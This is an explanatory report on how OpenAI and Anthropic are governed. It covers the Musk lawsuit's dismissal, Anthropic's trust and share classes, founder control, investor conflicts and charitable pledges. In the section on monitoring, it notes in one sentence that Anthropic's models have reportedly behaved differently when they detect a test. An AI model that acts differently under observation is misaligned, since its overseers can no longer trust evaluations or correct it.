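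The case depended on when Musk's claim arose, because he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. The claim had to date from August 2021 or later. OpenAI argued it was older, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said this deal had removed the profit caps, although OpenAI maintained in 2025 that its capped structure was still in place. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to throw out the case over timing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts and she wanted a jury to hear them.

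On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They finished while Judge Gonzalez Rogers was hearing the first witness on what OpenAI might have to pay, an expert who traced $134 billion of its value to Musk's donations. The verdict was only advisory, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

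The jury stopped at the first question on its form, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken it or unjustly enriched themselves. The verdict therefore doesn't support what OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters, that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", or Musk's written claim that "the only question" was when his former partners had stolen the charity.

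According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that this would be difficult because the date the time limit expired was a question of fact. Even if Musk won on that point, the lower court would probably hold further proceedings before anyone ruled on the trust.

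The verdict did not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California's memorandum says that it does not affect other litigation, and that the state agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. If OpenAI misled the state about the recapitalisation, or the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties, California's attorney general can still sue. After Musk's defeat, protection of the public's interest in these assets depends almost entirely on the two elected attorneys general and their staff.

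### The Foundation's wealth and its giving

The Foundation is very rich on paper. By late 2026 its stake in OpenAI had fallen from 26% to about 22.5%, presumably because OpenAI had issued new shares, but the company had become more valuable. During the trial Musk's side valued OpenAI at $800 billion, which would make the smaller stake worth about $180 billion.

To fund grants, the Foundation has to sell shares, receive dividends or find money elsewhere, because it cannot spend the value of shares it still holds. Selling ordinary shares would not remove its right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares, but it would make it easier for other shareholders to remove those directors.

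The charitable commitments of OpenAI's nonprofit are small or vague compared with its stake in the company, which was worth $130 billion at the recapitalisation in October 2025. The nonprofit had given away little before then. In September 2025 it announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, equal to about 0.04% of that stake. With the recapitalisation it pledged $25 billion, about a fifth of the stake, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI, but it gave no timetable. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. OpenAI has described its nonprofit as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum.

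The Foundation also has reasons to favour grants that help the company. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may avoid funding safety research that might expose flaws in OpenAI's models, and may respond to unemployment by teaching people to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's record gives some support to this concern. In its letter to California, OpenAI listed among its good works a $50 million programme for 15 research institutions, part of which was access to OpenAI's products.

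## Public benefit without charity status: Anthropic's trust and board

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) that no charity controls. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose most of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust, chose its first members and did not publish the trust's full terms until October 2026.

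### Why a company and not a charity

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, trace the choice to the founders' belief that a lab can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Leading in those areas requires investors, whom OpenAI had attracted by putting a for-profit arm under its charity. Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI at the time, but they chose a simpler form for their own company.

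As a company, Anthropic has no exemption from income tax, and its investors could not claim a tax deduction for the money they put in, whereas OpenAI's donors could. But it could sell shares from the start with no cap on investors' returns. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand by the time it applied to list on the stock market. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the listing raised another $81.3 billion and a private placement raised $26 billion more.

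The public lost more than the company did when Anthropic was set up without charity status. Unlike the assets of OpenAI's charity, Anthropic's property belongs to the company, and through it to the shareholders. No attorney general supervises Anthropic as a charity, and if it abandons its purpose, nobody can force it to give the value of what it has built to a similar cause.

In 2023 Anthropic explained that it wanted more than PBC status because that status allows directors to consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so. Shareholders elect directors and can remove or sue them, and directors are often paid in stock, so they have a strong incentive to put shareholders first. Unlike customers and workers, the general public cannot negotiate terms with a company, although AI might do it great harm or great good, and the law has not yet adapted. The trust was meant to give directors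 an incentive to consider the public, as "a different kind of stockholder" that could replace directors who neglected the public.

This is a good argument for letting someone other than investors choose directors, but it doesn't show that a private trust should choose them. A charity can also have the right to choose directors, as OpenAI's foundation does, and an attorney general would then supervise how the charity used it. Anthropic did not discuss that option when it announced the trust.

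### How the trust works

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but carries no right to profits. Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It then spent two years improving the legal design and created the Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023.

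The trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. At first it could choose one of five directors. This would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and the trust would have a majority within four years in any case. Anthropic phased in the power because it wanted time to correct an untested design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow. The board later expanded to seven seats, and the trust now fills four of them.

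Trustees may also ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need, though it can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer data. The company must warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include a transfer of most of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model.

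The LTBT is legally a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A charitable trust serves the public, and the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. A purpose trust pursues an aim that need not be charitable, and the people who set it up can name who may enforce it. The LTBT could hardly be a charitable trust, because its trustees must make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance the law requires of a PBC, which includes profit.

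The trustees, the company and the founders can all enforce the trust's terms. Sharma explains that other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. At the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, that stake would have been worth something like $100 billion, depending on how many shares carried votes. Shareholders need only $2 million of stock to sue a listed PBC's directors for neglecting their duty to balance competing interests, but humanity, the intended beneficiary, can't bring either kind of case.

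Anthropic says that trustees own no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not all of them. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

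Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so a trustee who often quarrels with management needs the other trustees' support to stay.

The original design allowed three ways to change the trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
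- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The majority required would rise over time.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe", needed because nobody had tried such a trust before. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders could not tell how easily investors could use it, because the company did not publish the size of the majority required. The writer known as loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and presumed that the unpublished trust agreement did. As late as October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as opaque. Anthropic filed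 the trust agreement with its share registration later that month.

### What the trustees show about influence

The first trustees came largely from effective altruism, AI safety and global health. Their successors came from other fields.

| Trustee | Position when appointed | Background | Still a trustee in late October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell | Yes, as chair |
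| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | GiveWell has recommended its programmes | No |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Later chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | No |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | AI safety researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy | No |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | Founded the Georgetown think tank where Helen Toner worked | No |
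| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | National security | Yes |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | Law | No, he joined Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Economics | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Physics | Yes, since October 2026 |

People with close ties to effective altruism therefore held formal power over Anthropic, including one who later ran the organisation set up to support the movement. Anthropic's board, not the movement, appointed them, so their selection is better evidence of whom the founders knew and trusted than of effective altruists controlling the company.

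The trustees' ties to effective altruism should count as influence only if they changed a decision, and the trust's main decisions are its choices of directors. By October 2026 it had elected Jay Kreps, who ran a software company; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. An ordinary nominating committee might have chosen much the same people. Kreps and Hastings joined while people with ties to effective altruism still dominated the trust. The trustees may have looked for qualities in these directors that outsiders cannot see, but nothing public suggests that they used their positions to put members of the movement on the board.

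Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. None of the four trustees in late October 2026 was an AI safety researcher, although the trust must approve some of Anthropic's assessments of catastrophic risk. Christiano could have judged such an assessment himself, but he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). But a trustee also needs to notice when managers are being evasive and stand up to them, and Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve and has a Nobel Prize, has little need of Anthropic's approval.

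### A majority that lasted about a month

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the notice. Narasimhan joined Kreps, Hastings and Liddell, which gave the trust four of the seven directors. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei, whom the common shareholders had elected, and Yasmin Razavi, who represented investors.

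Kreps resigned in May. According to loops' post, the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October, which left the board with three trust appointees and three other directors. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei could win a vote even if all the trust's appointees opposed him. The trustees could have ended this at any time by electing someone. They left the seat empty for more than four months while the company prepared to list its shares, though they may have been searching carefully for the right person.

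### The founders' share

In the months before the listing, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders extra votes for the first time. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
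| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

There is only one Class F share, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion between them. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a separate fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, but they control just over half the general vote. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged to, they will own about 2% and still control just over half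 the vote.

Amodei cannot use the Class F share alone, because the founders vote it as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Public shareholders cannot overrule the trust, because together they hold less than half the votes. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can if the employees side with them. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. The trust is harder to remove because the founders need the employees' agreement. But both groups work for the company and own stock in it, so they are more likely than outsiders to want to remove the trust when it blocks something profitable.

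### A safety decision that costs revenue

Suppose Anthropic has promised its customers a new model, and its safety staff ask for 90 more days of testing. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If the delay cost 25% of that, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion, which it could easily afford with $131 billion on hand. The pressure to release on time would come instead from its commitment to about $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's estimate. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

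Amodei and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer are the first to decide whether to wait. If they want to, shareholders can do very little about it, because they cannot vote the directors out and a court would probably not help them. Gadinis (2026) cites a July 2026 Delaware ruling confirming that directors of a public benefit corporation need not put shareholders' wealth first.

If Amodei wants to release the model anyway, stopping him is much harder. The board can overrule him, and its safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, could warn it of the danger. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions must go to the board. The trustees have no authority over daily management, and their approval is needed only if Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with the risks from its rivals'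 models. Otherwise, they would have to replace their directors with people who will stop the release or dismiss Amodei, and by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

The structure therefore makes it safe for Amodei to be cautious but does much less to make him cautious.

### A takeover offer

Now suppose a large technology company offers Anthropic's shareholders 50% more than the market price.

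1. Under Delaware law the directors must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. The trust elects most of the directors, and they may refuse a high price if they think the buyer would be careless with AI.
2. If the directors accept, the shareholders vote. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so they can reject the deal even if every other shareholder wants it.
3. If the directors refuse, the bidder can try to buy Class A shares directly. But even if it bought all of them, it would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not replace a single director while the founders voted together.

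A sale needs the agreement of both the founders and the trust's directors. Existing investors also cannot easily build up control. Amazon, for example, has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo.

The protection is weakest if the founders want to sell and the trust does not. The founders would then need the employees' help to overrule the trust, and a 50% premium would make many employees much richer. The founders have pledged to give away most of their stock, which reduces their temptation to sell, but the employees may not have made the same pledge.

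KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share lapses, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. A bidder could still win the seats that the trust does not fill, but not quickly, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission gains control of the trust's share. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose.

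### The mission or the founders?

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and there is some evidence for this. In a letter to investors, the founders point to their costly decision to hold back their most capable model. Gadinis makes the main argument for the structure, that directors who do not depend on shareholders can put the public first and ignore a falling share price. The Class F share is also a poor way to enrich the founders because it brings them no money.

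But founders may want voting control even if they have no mission to protect. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually keeps most of the votes with the founders. Anthropic is unusual because of its trust, which already kept investors from choosing most of the board before the founders had any extra votes. The Class F share adds some protection for the mission, mainly against a merger or a shareholder revolt, but it also protects the founders against the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, he and the other founders could ask the employees to help them weaken or abolish the trust.

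The founders have other advantages over the trust. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trust's power to elect directors was designed to check the company's leaders, but it has also given one of them more say over who sits on the board.

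Trustees and directors also depend on managers to tell them what is going wrong. Gadinis considers monitoring Anthropic's weak point. The company has warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models, that the models have behaved differently when they detect a test, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. OpenAI's directors had to rely heavily on second-hand accounts when they dismissed Altman, and Anthropic's trustees are even further from the daily work than those directors were.

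On balance, the structure protects the founders' judgement more than it protects the mission. This makes no difference as long as the founders are right about safety. If they are wrong, the trust is the main internal check, and Frazier calls choosing five people for that role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

There is no publicly known case of the trust overruling the founders. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, no trustee objected in public, though they may have agreed with the change or argued against it in private. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to repeat the report every year, so the trustees now have a regular opportunity to disagree openly.

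## Philanthropists as investors, and wealth pledged to charity

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own shares in the company, so they have no financial interest in its share price, but many of the people who fund AI safety work do. Some of them invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it was a few months old. Since then, the company, its founders and its employees have promised or set aside stock worth about $250 billion for good causes, valued at the price of the November 2026 share offering.

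### Grants, investments and promises

A donor who makes a grant gets no shares or repayment, but may get something else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, for example, came with a board seat. An investor buys part of a company and hopes to sell it later for more. The investor may be a philanthropist, or a charity investing its savings. US law lets a private foundation count an investment towards the sum it must pay out each year, if the investment's main purpose is charity rather than profit. People who pledge shares to charity keep them until they make the gift, and can usually change their minds before then.

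The early money effective altruists put into Anthropic bought shares that are now worth a great deal, though it is easily mistaken for grants. Most of the "charitable billions" in headlines about Anthropic's stock market listing have been pledged but not yet donated.

Each creates a different conflict of interest when the same people pay for criticism of AI companies and profit from those companies.

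| | Who holds the wealth afterwards? | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The recipient | The recipient may avoid criticising the donor, or companies the donor likes |
| Investment | The investor, as shares | If the critics persuade governments to restrict AI, the person who funds them may lose money |
| Promise to give away shares | The person who made the promise | Charities that hope for a gift have a reason to stay friendly, and the promiser gets credit before giving anything |

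The second conflict can arise even for a donor who plans to spend every dollar of profit on saving lives. GiveWell's best charities need roughly $5,000 to save a life. A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.1 billion to what its founders have promised to give away, which at that rate would save more than 200,000 lives if the charities could absorb so much money. An effective altruist who owns shares in an AI company therefore has a moral reason to want it to do well, and may find that reason harder to distrust than greed.

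### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a nonprofit later renamed Polaris Ventures), and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who is not generally considered an effective altruist.

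This is one of the more likely cases of the movement's money changing something. ChatGPT was still 18 months away, and a new lab that talked about catastrophic risk and had no product was an unusual investment. But the founders had just built GPT-3, and Schmidt's investment suggests they could have raised money elsewhere, perhaps more slowly or on worse terms.

The terms may have mattered more than the amount. That year Anthropic was asking investors to accept the forerunner of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were much more likely to welcome that than an ordinary venture capital firm would have been. Later investors accepted it too, but by then it was already in place and the company was in demand.

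### Bankman-Fried's $500 million

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's biggest donors, led Anthropic's next, much larger round. In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried and his companies. Their investment made up roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then.

Amodei later said that Bankman-Fried cared about AI safety but had shown enough warning signs that Anthropic kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. His investment helped pay for computing power when Anthropic had hardly any revenue. It is less clear whether the investment passes the counterfactual test. Google invested about $300 million within a year, which suggests that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere, though possibly not in the spring of 2022.

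FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Prosecutors said he had paid for investments such as Anthropic with his customers' deposits. The shares, nearly 8% of Anthropic, passed to the bankruptcy estate. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of them for $884 million, and a few months later it sold the rest for about $450 million. The total of roughly $1.3 billion was more than two and a half times what he had paid and went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

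The estate had to sell because creditors were waiting, but it missed a large gain. Even if later share issues had halved the stake to 4%, it would have been worth about $60 billion when Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. This complicates Tallinn's argument that he invests in AI companies to displace investors who don't care about safety. An investor can keep others out of a funding round, but the shares may later be sold to the kind of investor he meant to displace. In this case the sale mattered little, because the shares had no votes.

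Bankman-Fried had also publicly promised to give away most of his fortune. When FTX failed, charities that had planned around his money had no claim to it, and some that had already received grants faced demands to pay them back. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) quotes Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research funder Wild Animal Initiative, as saying that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

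### The case for holding AI shares

The simplest argument for investing is that the shares have risen enormously in value. A donor who put $1 million into Anthropic's first round and kept the shares can now give away far more than the $1 million they could have granted in 2021. Someone who thinks AI safety work will be at least as useful in 2027 as it was in 2021 should be glad that some donors waited.

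A cleverer argument is that AI shares gain most if AI develops fast, which is when the risk is greatest and safety work most needs money. If AI develops slowly, the shares do badly, but the world has less need of safety work. Effective altruists call this strategy mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has made the same argument about endowments in general. By her reasoning, a charity that fights pollution might do well to own shares in polluters.

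Suppose a charity has $100 million, and fast and slow progress in AI are equally likely. A broad index fund leaves it with $100 million either way. AI shares leave it with $180 million if progress is fast and $20 million if it is slow, which also averages $100 million. Suppose also that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. If one unit is the good that $1 million does when progress is slow, the charity does an average of (100 × 3 + 100 × 1) ÷ 2 = 200 units of good with the index fund and (180 × 3 + 20 × 1) ÷ 2 = 280 units with AI shares, or 40% more.

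The result depends on money being more useful when AI progress is fast. It could easily be less useful, because research takes years and a few months may be too short for the money to achieve anything. If a dollar does only half as much good when progress is fast, the index fund produces 75 units and the AI shares produce 55.

Share prices also follow profits rather than danger. A serious accident might bring strict regulation and a crash in AI shares just when safety groups need to expand. Anthropic's shares would fall if a more reckless competitor overtook it, which is close to the outcome its supporters fear most. The hedge is therefore a reason to own a basket of AI companies and chipmakers, not Anthropic in particular. Buying listed shares from other investors also gives the companies no new money, unlike the early investments in Anthropic.

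Holding shares can bring influence too, but investors in Anthropic can count on very little of it, given the founders' voting control.

### The case against

The first objection is that early investors funded the kind of AI development they feared. The first two rounds gave Anthropic cash for computers and staff, so anyone who thinks another frontier lab made the AI race worse should regard that cash as harmful, however well the investors spend their profits. This is the same dispute as the one over the participation argument, and people who reject that argument will not be persuaded by the size of the returns.

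The second objection is that the investors' money weakens independent criticism of AI companies. While Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, owned part of Anthropic, anyone who wanted to call for shutting down frontier labs had to consider that their most likely funder, Coefficient Giving, depended on the couple. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, publishes grades for the safety of Anthropic and its rivals. Even if an investor never interferes, grantees may hold back because they guess at what he would like, and readers may discount a good grade that Anthropic deserves.

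There is some evidence that the funding does not stop grantees from criticising Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and in November 2026 it led the campaign to call Anthropic unsafe. But this is only one group, and outsiders can't see the criticism that grantees decided not to publish.

In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Pollard reports this from a spokesperson's statement to *The New York Times*, and adds that the couple did not name the nonprofit. The transfer addresses the crudest suspicion, that they fund AI safety to make themselves richer. It also appears to be an actual gift, so they have done more than the founders have promised.

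The transfer does not remove the conflict, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. If its money goes to the causes the couple already support, their grantmakers still benefit from a high share price. Naming the nonprofit would let outsiders check who runs it, who votes its shares and whom it funds. According to Rijo, the exhibits to Anthropic's share registration show that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

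Diversification would help with both objections. Anthropic's founders, many of its employees and some of its earliest backers plan to fund similar causes with the same stock, so the AI safety field as a whole already has far more exposure to AI shares than mission hedging could justify. A charity in that position should probably sell its AI shares as soon as it can.

### What the founders promised

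Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, traces the public version of the pledge to an essay Amodei published in January 2026. Amodei argued there that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

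Together the founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, the pledge was worth about $112 billion:

1.69 billion shares × 80% = 1.352 billion shares

1.352 billion shares × $83 = $112.2 billion

Three weeks earlier Sataua had valued the same promise at $79.4 billion. The two valuations differ only because the earlier one used the share price from the last private funding round.

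Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's registration statement described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that do not bind the founders. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could use private foundations or donor-advised funds, or give to charities directly. A charity can sometimes sue a donor who breaks a promise if it has relied on the promise, for example by starting work on a new building. But the founders have made no promise to any particular charity, so probably nobody could sue them.

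The founders also cannot sell most of their shares yet. They agreed not to sell for up to 365 days after the 18 November prospectus, although some shares may become available after about 180 days. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million. They could give away that cash, almost $2 billion in all, at any time.

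There are reasons to take the pledge seriously despite the fine print. The founders made it in public and repeated it to investors, so breaking it would be embarrassing. They were also interested in giving before they were wealthy. Pollard retells Jared Kaplan's story of a car ride he shared with Amodei when both were doctoral students, during which they discussed how to investigate which charitable causes do the most good. And according to Sataua, each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling share is voted, so they don't need to hold on to stock to keep their votes.

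Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects the new AI donors to give more quickly than earlier ones, because they believe AI brings both extreme danger and great promise.

The pledge also doesn't specify causes. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that one of the founders would soon make a large gift to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children. Few effective altruists would choose that programme if they judged it by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Bessent did not name the founder or the amount, and it is unclear whether the gift would count towards the 80%. If it does, the founders could keep their promise while giving much of the money to causes unrelated to effective altruism.

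### Employees' gifts and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme that matches their gifts of stock. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who gives up $1 million of stock can therefore send $4 million to charity, which is an unusually strong incentive to give and to decide early.

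TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in about $53 billion of matching shares, with both valued at $95 a share. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to one. If every employee gets one of the two matching rates, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must belong to employees who get the higher rate.

Anthropic matches the gifts with non-voting Class N shares. Other shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares reduce their portion of the company. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic reported this cost to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

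Gifts to donor-advised funds are irrevocable, so a completed transfer is much more reliable than the founders' pledge. A pledge that an employee has not yet carried out falls between the two, though anyone who backed out would presumably lose the match.

But these funds have no deadline for passing the money on to working charities, so employees might give up their stock for good and then leave it in an account for 20 years. The founders might keep $112 billion, because nothing binds them to give it. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to know how quickly they will act.

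### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed to list its shares, Anthropic announced its own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares to the Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic said it would not use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

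The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity to make it easier to switch between different kinds of giving. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave similar reasons when they set up their own philanthropic company in 2015. The reason is fair, because paying cash to displaced workers, for example, might fit badly with the rules for charities.

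The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody outside Anthropic can make the Fund do anything. Anthropic owns the Fund, which owns shares in Anthropic, so no wealth leaves the company until the Fund gives something away. Economically, this is close to Anthropic reserving the right to issue new shares to good causes later. If a charity held the same stock, an attorney general could stop it from spending the proceeds on the company's own purposes. Under the current arrangement, a future board might lawfully decide to give very little.

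Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, notes that Anthropic calls the Fund roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation. The analogy is loose, because OpenAI's foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, while Anthropic's Fund is a subsidiary that answers to Anthropic's directors and so is clearly not an independent check on the company.

The Fund's shares are also mostly or entirely Class N. Anthropic told investors that Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated owner. An outside charity that receives stock from the Fund may therefore get votes, though too few to challenge the founders.

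It is not entirely clear whether stockholders approved the plan, because there has been no public report of the vote. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), published on 26 October, treated approval as still to come. But Anthropic's registration statement, made public the same day, shows that the company had contributed 846.8 million shares to the Fund, equal to 5% of its shares on 30 June. This suggests that stockholders had agreed by then, since the contribution required their consent. Any approval came from those who owned the company before the listing, so the decision had already been made when people bought shares in November.

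### What "every 50%" means

Anthropic did not say in its announcement how to count the 50% rises. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which puts the first step at $124.50. The rule for later steps can be read in two ways.

If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, the second step comes at $186.75 and the third at about $280. If each rise is 50% of the original baseline, the steps are $41.50 apart, so the second comes at $166 and the third at $207.50.

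The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial on a machine-written news site, pointed out the ambiguity before anyone had reported a baseline. It assumed a baseline of $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in its last private round, and found that a company worth $2 trillion would have passed one step under the first reading and two under the second.

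The gap widens as the price rises. The table uses the $83 baseline and shows what happens if the board adds the full 2% each time. The dollar values are based on Anthropic being worth $1.5 trillion at $83, with no other new shares issued.

| Share price | Company's value | Fund's share if rises compound | Fund's share if each rise is half the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $1.5 trillion | 5% ($75 billion) | 5% ($75 billion) |
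| $124.50 | $2.25 trillion | 7% ($158 billion) | 7% ($158 billion) |
| $166 | $3 trillion | 7% ($210 billion) | 9% ($270 billion) |
| $249 | $4.5 trillion | 9% ($405 billion) | 13% ($585 billion) |
| $830 | $15 trillion | 15% ($2.25 trillion) | 41% ($6.15 trillion) |

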